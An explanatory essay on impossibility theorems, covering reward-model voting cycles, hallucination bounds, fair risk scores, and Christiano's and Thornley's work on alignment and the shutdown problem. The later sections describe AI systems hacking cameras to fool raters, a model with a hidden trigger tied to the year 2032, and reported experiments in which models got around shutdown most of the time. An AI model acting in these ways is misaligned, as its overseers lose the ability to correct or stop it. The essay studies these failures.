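A single cycle among hundreds of responses makes exact representation impossible, so the theorem gives little information about how bad the best scores are. Liu and colleagues leave bounds on this error to future work, but simple counting gives one. Suppose a share c of all triples of responses form cycles. Any scores contradict the majority on at least one pair in each of these triples. Each pair belongs to k − 2 triples, so the scores must contradict the majority on at least c/3 of all pairs. For a large panel under impartial culture, that is at least 2.9%.

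When there are many responses, the true figure under impartial culture is much higher. In a large panel, the margin between two responses behaves like the difference between two random terms, one for each response, plus an independent term that belongs to the pair alone. The pair's own term supplies a third of the variance, and scores can't capture it. By Sheppard's formula, the best scores then contradict the majority on a share of about

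arccos(√(2/3))/π ≈ 19.6%

of pairs. So "almost every majority" is also out of reach here.

But these majorities are thin. With 1,000 annotators, the average majority under impartial culture is about 513 to 487, and the majorities that the best scores contradict are about 506 to 494 on average. If we measure the loss by how many people a score overrules rather than how many pairs it gets wrong, it is small and shrinks as the panel grows.

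### Cycles in annotator data

Measurements of majority cycles among real annotators are scarce. *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) combined crowd workers' judgments of documents for search queries. When the workers had to choose one document from each pair, over 90% of triples were consistent. But if the first document tied with the second and the second with the third, the first tied with the third only 32% of the time. A score for each document can still fit these ties, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

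In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) had panels of five professional designers rank the output of four image generators on nine criteria, with 80 prompts for each. They compared the designers' agreement and majority cycles with those of random rankings. Agreement was moderate, but the data differed significantly from random on every criterion. Impartial culture is therefore the wrong model for these annotators, and the 19.6% figure is probably too pessimistic for them.

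Language models also act as judges, and a single model's judgments can be inconsistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports that when models compared long answers to questions, their choices formed cycles in 4.7% of testable triples for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Choosing at random between each pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples. Because each cycle comes from one judge's choices, these rates reflect unreliable labels more than disagreement between people.

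Some of the other evidence comes from artificial data. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tests its alternative to reward models on data sets of 216 to 363 cyclic cases. It built the cycles by switching criteria, so that a beats b on honesty, for example, while b beats c on helpfulness. Such data can show that a model can represent cycles, but not that annotators produce them.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), an example of what developers do in practice, uses an ordinary reward model to approximate preference data that are partly cyclic. Its pipeline looks for cycles and near ties, and corrects or down-weights labels that conflict with a model checked against human-verified examples. This is sensible if the cycles come from careless labelling, but if they come from groups of people who want different things, the pipeline removes the disagreement from the data without resolving it.

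### Arrow's theorem and human feedback

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem directly to RLHF, with annotators as voters and responses as alternatives. It also applies Amartya Sen's theorem that a rule that respects unanimity can't guarantee two or more people a private sphere where their own preference decides. But *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) argues that well-known results don't apply immediately because the two settings differ. For example, voters rank every candidate, while annotators see a tiny sample of the possible responses and the reward model has to score the rest.

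A more basic problem is that standard RLHF doesn't try to satisfy Arrow's conditions. Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that its usual training method ranks responses by their Borda count, if the reward model can give any score to any response. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, illustrate the result with five people who choose a colour:

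| Number of people | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | red | green | blue |
| 3 | blue | red | green |

Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so RLHF favours red, although three of the five rank blue first. Without green, blue would win, so the rule violates IIA. The majority preferences in this profile contain no cycle, so some scores would agree with every majority, but the training method produces scores that contradict the 60% majority for blue over red.

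*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) finds further failures when the reward must be a linear function of a response's features. The Borda count is then unavailable, and the usual training method and its broad generalisations fail basic axioms. The paper also proposes new rules with better guarantees. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) ask why RLHF works so well despite such failures. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, their answer is that RLHF respects pairwise majorities if only one evaluator labels each comparison. This is only limited reassurance, because one label per comparison can't show how divided people are.

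According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that social choice theory offers alternatives to current RLHF methods.

### Mixing responses instead of scoring them

One alternative is to drop the score. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a model learns how likely people are to prefer one response to another, and two language models then compete to give the preferred response. At equilibrium, neither can do better by changing its strategy.

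Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium always gives the same response if and only if some response beats every other by a majority. Otherwise it is a mixed strategy that chooses at random among at least three responses. In the Luce model with bounded weights and a fixed number of annotators, the probability that such a majority winner exists tends to zero as the number of responses, k, grows. Ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls as 1/√k for three annotators and as 1/k for any even number of annotators from four up.

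Liu and colleagues regard this as good news, because a mixture can preserve minority preferences, while a language model trained to the limit on a single score collapses to one response. But their examples show that minorities get little protection. In one, a response wins 53%, 52% and 51% of comparisons with its three rivals, and the equilibrium always gives that response. In another, four responses form a cycle, and one of them never appears in the equilibrium. So a minority of 49% may never get the response it prefers, and whether the model mixes responses depends on cycles, not on the minority's size. They also note that annotators usually rank only a few responses and that training stops early, so the collapse under RLHF is partial in practice.

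Maura-Rivero and colleagues identify this equilibrium with the maximal lottery, an older voting rule. Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt had shown that it is the only rule that satisfies the key conditions of Arrow's theorem when society may choose by lottery. Randomising therefore escapes Arrow's theorem, but annotators may still gain by lying. Random dictatorship removes that incentive, and *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses it as its main example of a strategyproof way to combine annotators' preferences.

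Requiring a reward model to agree with only most majorities, instead of all of them, largely removes the problem of cycles, at least where people agree more than chance would predict. It doesn't solve the problem in the colour example, which has no cycles.

### Hallucination on infinitely many inputs

A language model hallucinates when it states something false as if it were fact. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli, 2024) proved that for any language model, whatever its design or training data, there is some choice of correct answers for which it hallucinates on infinitely many inputs. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) gives a slightly stronger version, in which the same choice of correct answers works for every model.

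Both use a diagonal argument, like Turing's proof about the halting problem. Every language model is a program, so one can list them all as h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on. One can also list all possible inputs as s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on. Let the correct answer to each input sᵢ be some string that none of h₁, …, hᵢ gives. Then h₁ is wrong on every input, and h₁₀₀₀ is wrong on every input from s₁₀₀₀ onwards.

These correct answers are artificially constructed, and no program can compute them. "I don't know" must also count as wrong on infinitely many inputs, because a model that always gave that answer would otherwise never be wrong.

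The same construction shows why the theorem has little practical force. A program that has memorised the correct answers to the first billion inputs is also on the list, somewhere after position one billion. It fails on infinitely many inputs, but if people type one of those only once in a trillion queries, its hallucination rate is one in a trillion. Suzuki and colleagues prove more generally that a suitable training method and enough good data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, whatever the correct answers are. They need to know something in advance about how long inputs tend to be, since otherwise most queries could be longer than any the training data cover.

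They conclude that a diagonal argument can't explain the hallucinations that users actually see, and that these must come from the data or the algorithm. The first conclusion is convincing, but the second is less reassuring than it sounds, because "enough data" may be more than anyone could collect. If the correct answers follow no pattern, a model can only memorise them. There are about 2 × 10^14 ten-character strings of lower-case letters and spaces. If all were equally likely as inputs, it would take about 10^15 random examples to cover 99% of them. Language models do far better than this because real questions are repetitive and have patterns, but the theorem doesn't rely on either property.

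### Facts that appear only once

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Tauman Kalai (not the Kalai of the Fourier proof) and Santosh Vempala (2024), gives a lower bound on the rate of hallucination. The bound applies to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that nobody can work out from other facts. It assumes the model is calibrated, which roughly means that statements it generates with a given probability are, taken together, as common in reality as in its output.

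The bound uses an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Turing. If a fifth of the facts in a large random sample appear there exactly once, the next random fact has about a one-in-five chance of being absent from the sample. About a fifth of a calibrated model's output must therefore be statements that aren't in the sample. The model cannot distinguish the true unseen statements from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that fifth is false. The hallucination rate is thus at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, minus an allowance for miscalibration and some small error terms.

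Kalai and Vempala's result assumes that the training data are drawn from the true distribution and contain no errors. Suzuki and colleagues set it aside because they misread it as concerning training data that differ from the real world.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Vempala, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extends the argument by comparing generating statements with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that generates well gives valid statements higher probabilities than invalid ones, so its probabilities can serve as a test of validity. Up to correction terms, the model's error rate in generation is at least twice the error rate of that test on an equal mix of valid and invalid statements. The bound also covers errors with causes other than rare facts, such as a model too limited to learn the pattern, and models that answer prompts and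 may say "I don't know".

The three results are compatible because they measure different things. The diagonal theorem concerns the number of inputs, regardless of how likely they are. Suzuki and colleagues consider the probability of error as training data grow without limit, while Kalai and Vempala's bound applies to the data a model actually has. For any fixed distribution, the share of facts seen once tends to zero as the sample grows, so the lower bound disappears in the same limit where the positive theorem applies. The share may fall slowly, though. If a fact's frequency is inversely proportional to the 1.25th power of its rank, halving the share takes about 32 times as much data.

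Calibration is the assumption that developers can most easily give up. A system that looks up answers in a checked database and otherwise says "I don't know" never hallucinates, but its output no longer resembles its training data. Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage abstaining because they score it zero, the same as a wrong answer. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the instructions. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a correct one gains one, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

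OpenAI published a comparison in September 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Abstaining removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers and very few of the correct ones, but more than half of the answers the newer model gave were still wrong. The diagonal theorem no longer applies once "never" is replaced with "rarely", but a low error rate on rare facts still requires more data or fewer answers.

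### Fair risk scores

Courts, lenders and hospitals use scores that estimate how likely a person is to reoffend, default or fall ill. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions for treating two groups fairly. In terms of reoffending, they are:

- Among people in either group with a score of 30%, 30% reoffend, and likewise for every other score. This is calibration.
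- People who don't reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can satisfy all three only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the score predicts perfectly.

A short calculation shows why. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend, and let D be the average score of those who reoffend minus the average score of those who don't. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to p. So the average score is p(1 − D) among those who don't reoffend, and it falls short of 1 by (1 − p)(1 − D) among those who do. If both quantities are the same in the two groups, then so is their sum, 1 − D. Since p(1 − D) is also the same, either the base rates are equal or D = 1, which means perfect prediction.

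Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version. If a score violates each condition by at most ε, then the base rates must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect, within a margin that tends to zero with ε. When calibration is exact, the same algebra gives an explicit bound. If the base rates are p₁ > p₂ and neither average differs between the groups by more than ε, then in each group

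D ≥ 1 − ε/(p₁ − p₂).

In data from Broward County, Florida, that researchers have used to study the COMPAS risk score, about 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years. For a gap of 12 points, the bound gives:

| Largest difference allowed | D must be at least |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 92% |
| 5 points | 58% |
| 10 points | 17% |
| 12 points or more | no restriction |

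A theorem about what happens as ε tends to zero rules out little when ε is about as large as the gap in base rates.

### What small tolerances allow

Andrew Bell and colleagues (2023) explored that room in *The Possibility of Fairness*. They studied yes-or-no predictions and a related impossibility. Alexandra Chouldechova had shown in 2017 that any such prediction satisfies

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate),

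where v is the share of flagged people who do reoffend. If two groups have different base rates, an imperfect prediction that flags some actual reoffenders in each group can't give them the same v and the same two error rates. Bell and colleagues allowed small differences instead, and found many models that met all the relaxed conditions, both by analysis and in experiments on five real data sets.

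It is easy to find numbers that fit. Take 1,000 people in each group, base rates of 50% and 40%, and a tolerance of five percentage points:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 250 | 220 |
| Wrongly flagged | 107 | 118 |
| Flagged people who reoffend | 70.0% | 65.1% |
| False positive rate | 21.4% | 19.7% |
| False negative rate | 50.0% | 45.0% |

All three differences are within the tolerance, although the base rates differ by ten percentage points and the prediction misses about half of those who reoffend. The experiments matter because the data determine whether a model with these error rates exists.

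A tolerance fixed in percentage points allows larger relative differences when rates are low. With these base rates, equal values of v and equal false negative rates force the false positive rate in group 1 to be 1.5 times that in group 2. For a system that flags few people, the rates might be 3% and 2%, which passes a test with a tolerance of one point even though innocent members of group 1 are 50% more likely to be flagged.

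Claire Lazar Reich and Suhas Vijaykumar escaped in another way in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), without any tolerance. They kept the scores calibrated and equalised the error rates of the decisions based on them, instead of the average scores. Suppose that a court flags everyone with a score above 50%, the base rates are again 50% and 40%, and each group has only two scores:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
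|---|---|---|
| High score | 75% | 67% |
| Low score | 33% | 25% |
| Reoffenders with the high score | 60% | 60% |
| Others with the high score | 20% | 20% |

Every score is calibrated, and both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%. The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues still holds, since people who don't reoffend have an average score of 42% in group 1 and 33% in group 2. That difference affects no one if the court only checks whether a score is above or below 50%, but it matters if judges see the scores themselves or if someone later moves the threshold to 70%.

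Equalising error rates can also make predictions worse. Geoff Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, showed how to equalise one error measure while keeping calibration by replacing the scores of randomly chosen people in the better-predicted group with that group's average. Some of these people lose an accurate low score, and nobody in the other group gets a better prediction.

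Allowing small differences removes the formal conflict in many realistic cases, and the people affected may accept the result if the gap in base rates is small. But five percentage points is a large tolerance when a system evaluates many people. If each group contains 100,000 people who won't reoffend, it permits 5,000 more wrongful flags in one group than in the other.

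## How to test whether "almost always" escapes an alignment impossibility

Some alignment researchers reject a training method as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to go badly wrong, even if they don't know how likely that is. If every method fails this test, the result resembles Arrow's theorem in that no method always works, but one might still work almost always.

### The builder–breaker method

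Paul Christiano described this method in *My research methodology* (2021). He proposes a training algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story in which it produces an egregiously misaligned AI system, his term for one that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he can tell even one, he rejects the algorithm. He also rejects algorithms that can't compete with ordinary, unsafe ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano directs, presents the method in *Eliciting latent knowledge* as a game between a "builder", who proposes a training strategy, and a "breaker", who looks for a counterexample.

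In one of Christiano's examples, the builder proposes an AI that predicts what its cameras would show after each possible plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the plan it expects to get the best rating. The breaker replies that the AI may understand the world better than the raters, and could then find a plan that hacks the cameras and fakes a video that looks better than any real outcome. Christiano thinks this is pretty likely to happen eventually but far from certain, and he rejects the algorithm without determining how likely the failure is.

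The breaker's story has to be possible. Against another algorithm, Christiano imagined an AI that predicts events by simulating the world atom by atom. He then realised this was impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He dropped that version but found that a less detailed model of the world caused the same problem for the algorithm.

Christiano gives several reasons for such a strict standard. Thinking of one failure is often quicker than working out how an algorithm usually behaves. Researchers can use toy cases, and a method that survives has a good chance of working even if future AI differs from what they expect. He also thinks some failures are so far from what developers want that it should be possible to rule them out completely. For example, unzipping a malicious file should never let it record your keystrokes, however compression works.

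One objection is that every algorithm fails under some conditions. Christiano concedes that his task may be impossible, and in 2021 he put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. If all his algorithms failed, he would try to combine the failure stories into an explanation of why alignment might be impossible, which he would also count as success.

He compares the method to early cryptography, when researchers who lacked precise definitions told stories about how someone might learn a secret. The definitions they eventually adopted require security against every efficient attacker, but only with overwhelming probability over the choice of key, so they allow rare failures. For example, an attacker who guesses a 128-bit key at random has a one in 3.4 × 10^38 chance of being right.

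ARC's current plan also combines the two standards. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes the aim as estimating how often a model would cause a catastrophe on a given distribution of inputs, then training the model until that estimate is acceptably low. The standard for inputs is therefore "almost always". But the estimate must be reliable even if training has shaped the model to look safe, so ARC wants to derive it from the model's internal workings rather than from samples of its behaviour. Sampling is acceptable for learning what users ask, because their questions haven't been optimised to mislead.

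In the worst case, even full access to a finished model may not help. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful beyond its outputs. ARC hopes to avoid this problem by watching the model's structure form during training.

Jacob Hilton of ARC explains in *Low probability estimation* (2025) that failures too rare to show up in samples still matter because they can become much more likely when the inputs change. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

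In *returning to arc* (2026), Christiano gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. He thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant probability that ARC will know within 6–12 months.

### An eight-step procedure

The procedure below combines the methods behind the theorems on voting, computing and machine learning, and is not an established protocol. It starts from a claim that no system can meet certain conditions on every input.

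1. List every system that meets the conditions exactly, including useless ones such as dictatorships and constant rules. If one of them is acceptable, there is no impossibility to escape. If the list is incomplete, an apparent escape may only be close to an exact solution that you missed.
2. Choose which condition to weaken, how likely each input is, how to measure the distance between two systems, and what failure rate to tolerate. Do this before testing, or it will be tempting to pick a distribution that favours a particular system. If you can't defend any distribution, "almost always" has no definite meaning. You then need a guarantee for a whole family of distributions, as in smoothed analysis, or for every input.
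3. Work out the trivial bounds. A system that fails on at least one input has a failure rate no lower than the probability of the least likely input, so a tolerance below that is no relaxation. Then find the failure rate of a system that chooses at random. A tolerance above that excludes almost nothing.
4. Measure how often realistic candidates fail as the problem grows. If the rate levels off, these candidates don't escape. If it falls exponentially, the impossibility matters little under that distribution. A rate that falls like 1/√n may or may not be good enough, depending on how large n gets.
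5. Try to prove that every system with a low failure rate is close to an exact solution. If you succeed, the weaker condition allows nothing new. Also look for a hybrid that rarely fails but is far from every exact solution. It may be a real escape, or it may reveal a gap in the list, as the switching rule for NAND did.
6. Make small random changes to the cases where a candidate fails. If the failures persist, they fill a solid region and noise won't remove them. If most disappear, they lie near a boundary.
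7. Let an optimiser choose the inputs or outputs, and measure the failure rate again. If it rises sharply, the earlier rate applies only when nobody is searching for failures.
8. Multiply the rate by the number of uses and the harm per failure. If one failure would be irreversible, calculate the chance of at least one instead.

### Majority preferences and reward models

Suppose developers want a reward model whose scores agree with the majority of annotators on every pair of responses. This problem has no exact solution when the majority preferences form a cycle.

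The developers could ask for scores that match every majority on most prompts, but Liu and colleagues showed that this fails when a few annotators with similar views of every response compare many of them. A more promising relaxation is to let the scores contradict up to 5% of majorities. With 100 responses there are 4,950 pairs, and a cycle guarantees only one contradiction, so this tolerance is looser than the original condition. It is still strict enough to exclude random scores, which contradict half of the majorities.

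Whether the scores can meet it depends on the annotators. Under impartial culture they can't, because even the best scores contradict about 19.6% of majorities when there are many responses. Now suppose that the responses differ in quality and each annotator independently prefers the better of any two 60% of the time. Scores that follow quality then contradict the following share of majorities:

| Annotators | Majorities contradicted |
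|---|---|
| 5 | 32% |
| 101 | 2% |
| 1,001 | less than one in a billion |

The problem with five annotators is that their majorities are often wrong, and forcing the scores to match them would make the scores worse. With 1,001 annotators, scores that follow quality easily meet the tolerance.

Majority voting is then close to a constant rule, as in an election with a clear favourite. Being close to an exact solution is a problem only if that solution is unwanted. Here it is acceptable, because the developers don't know the ranking in advance and want different panels to agree on it.

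If the data contain a cycle, developers can test whether it recurs by recruiting a new panel from the same population. If 100 annotators produce a cycle among three responses, a new panel of 100 will reproduce it less than one time in five when the population's three majorities are only 52% to 48%, but more than 99.8% of the time when they are two to one, as in Condorcet's example. More careful labelling won't remove a cycle that persists like this, because it reflects a real disagreement.

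Training on scores that meet the 5% tolerance can still teach a language model to give the worst response. Suppose the majority preferences rank 100 responses without a cycle, and the scores follow that ranking except that they put the worst response first. The scores contradict the majority on 99 of the 4,950 pairs, or 2%, so they pass. But training favours high scores, so the model learns to give the response that loses to all the others.

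A better condition would be that the model's response never loses to an alternative by more than, say, 60% to 40%. No method can guarantee this either, because ten equal groups of annotators can rank ten responses in a cycle so that each response loses to another by 90% to 10%. Developers would have to measure how often large majorities of real annotators prefer an alternative to the responses that training favours.

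Suppose the model goes against a majority on one prompt in 1,000. A service with a billion requests a day would give a million such responses. That may be tolerable if people are choosing between two jokes, but not if they are asking about a medicine. The developers can give up matching every majority, but they still need a strict limit on how often the model goes against a large majority when the stakes are high.

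### Thornley's shutdown theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In his setting, the agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent the pressing, or try to cause it, and its choice changes only the probability that someone presses the button.

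His First Theorem has six conditions:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It predicts what it would do next and takes this into account.
- It doesn't care whether it has tried to interfere with the button, if everything else is the same.
- It doesn't mind if probability shifts between outcomes to which it is indifferent.
- Its preferences are transitive.
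- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it prefers a higher chance of the first and a lower chance of the second.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to stay on always tries to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers to shut down always tries to get it pressed. The size of the effect doesn't matter. An agent that prefers to stay on will interfere even if that only lowers the chance of shutdown from 50% to 49%.

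The Second Theorem makes such preferences hard to avoid. It adds completeness, meaning that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Without completeness, the agent can also have a preferential gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is indifferent. Slightly improving one of the options always breaks indifference but may not close a preferential gap.

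In Thornley's example, an agent discovers between 0 and 5 facts in either a short or a long run. When two runs have the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If its preferences are complete and transitive, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 pairs of one short run and one long run.

### A candidate approximate version

The natural question is whether an agent whose preferences are almost complete could usually leave the button alone. The following calculation is an illustration, not an established result. Suppose there are m possible numbers of facts, and the agent has gaps in a share η of the pairs that combine a short run with a long one. Its preferences are still transitive, and it still prefers more facts when the lengths are equal. Then it has a strict preference in at least

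1 − 1/m − η

of those pairs. It can't be indifferent between one short run and two different long ones, because it would then have to be indifferent between the two long ones, and it prefers the one with more facts. So each short run accounts for at most one case of indifference, and all other missing preferences are gaps.

If there are 100 possible numbers of facts and 5% of the pairs have gaps, the agent has a preference in at least 94% of the pairs. If shutdown turns a long run into a short one and every pair is equally likely to be at stake, the First Theorem implies that the agent interferes with the button at least 94% of the time.

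Allowing rare violations of transitivity does little better. Suppose preferences are complete, and the agent is indifferent between each of two short runs and the same long run. Since it prefers one of the short runs to the other, these three options violate transitivity. If the agent is indifferent in a share q of the pairs, then when m is large, at least about q² of the triples that mix lengths violate transitivity in this way. An agent that violates transitivity in only 1% of those triples can therefore lack a preference in at most about 10% of the pairs. The First Theorem assumes transitivity, so this second count limits only how often the agent lacks a preference, not how it acts.

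In this example, a small relaxation achieves almost nothing. To have no preference about how long it runs, the agent needs a gap in nearly every pair with different run lengths, which means giving up completeness for those pairs altogether.

Thornley has proposed such agents, and David Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained them in small grid games. The agents have preferences only between runs of the same length and choose at random between lengths. In the tests, they collected nearly as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. Thorstad objects that choosing lengths at random can greatly reduce performance. For example, an agent that can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one will average 50.5. The designers' usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it compares the agent only with the best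 result for each length.

Other exact solutions include agents that don't know anyone can shut them down, such as the game-playing system MuZero. *Only a hack can solve the shutdown problem* proposes a utility function that gives no value to affecting the button, and notes that this function violates one of Thornley's conditions. No complete list of these solutions exists, and Thornley found no condition that a useful agent could clearly learn to violate in a way that would keep it safe.

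### The missing distribution and distance

The calculation treats every pair of runs as equally likely, which is convenient but unrelated to the situations a deployed agent would face. One could instead use a distribution over the goals an agent might learn. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes work by Alexander Turner and colleagues in which most goals favour avoiding shutdown, because shutdown removes every later option. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to optimal behaviour in training. Thorstad finds this assumption implausible, because agents generalise from their training. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake merely because it has never seen one.

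Thorstad also points out that an agent learns from a shutdown request that continuing may be dangerous, which could change its preference. Existential risk therefore depends on how agents behave when someone has asked them to stop and carrying on would be catastrophic. Nobody knows how to draw a representative sample of such situations.

It is also unclear how to measure failure or distance. Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), count a shutdown problem as solved if the expected utility for humans isn't negative. An agent would pass if it caused a loss of 500,000 in one case out of a million and a benefit of 1 in each of the others. Under the definition in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), an agent may resist shutdown for a while as long as it shuts down later. Two agents could also act identically in every test and differ only in the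 one case that leads to disaster.

Researchers can measure how often models resist shutdown in a particular test. Thorstad reports an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models mathematics problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) got around the shutdown 88–95% of the time. An instruction to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the instruction took priority over everything else, the rate for Grok 4 fell to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by also explaining how to comply.

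These rates come from one task with no serious consequences, and the three models date from 2025. The problem also has no obvious measure of size against which to plot resistance, though patience is one candidate. Thornley's Third Theorem shows that more patient agents will give up more to influence the button. An agent that would rather discover 101 facts tomorrow than 50 today will give up the 50 to avoid a shutdown that would prevent it from discovering the 101.

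In most of the voting examples, small changes could only remove failures, but here they can destroy a solution. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an agent that receives just enough reward for shutting down to make it indifferent. If avoiding shutdown would slightly reduce its reward, the agent allows shutdown. If it can gain slightly by using the button's parts for something else, it avoids shutdown. Exact indifference is the boundary between these cases, so almost any disturbance makes the agent prefer one option. Preferential gaps are more robust because they can survive small improvements to either option.

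Random tests also don't show what happens when an agent searches for a way around its training. Developers could penalise every kind of interference they can think of, such as blocking the button or threatening the person about to press it. Thornley argues that they still couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion to interference or had only learned to avoid those particular methods. A patient agent might then use considerable resources to find a method the developers hadn't considered.

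The final step is to compare the failure rate with the scale of use. If an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of successfully resisting each attempt to shut it down, and people make a million independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once is 63%. That is too high if a single success could be irreversible. The calculation is easy, but nobody has a defensible estimate of the rate.

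### When to drop a worst-case requirement

Developers can drop a worst-case requirement if a useful system fails rarely enough under every plausible distribution, stays within the tolerated failure rate when an optimiser searches for failures, and causes acceptable harm at the expected scale of use. They don't need to prove that failures become exponentially rare. A rate of order 1/√n may be enough if n is large and each failure is easy to correct. The requirement to match every majority is a good candidate for relaxing, provided developers separately limit how often the model goes against large majorities.

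A low failure rate on random tests doesn't by itself show that "almost always" escapes an impossibility, since Hilton's hypothetical model would pass every ordinary test until 2032. A weak lower bound doesn't show it either, and neither does a low failure rate that a system achieves only by being close to a useless exact solution. Without a defensible distribution, as with the shutdown problem, developers have no basis for replacing "never" with a small probability.

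If every useful system must fail at a substantial rate, neither "always" nor "almost always" is achievable. Researchers then have to change the conditions more radically, as Thornley does by giving up completeness between runs of different lengths.

In the builder–breaker game, a failure's rarity is reassuring only if neither the AI nor an attacker can search for that failure. In Christiano's camera example, the AI searches for the plan with the best predicted rating, so it could find a hack even if only one plan in a trillion contained one.
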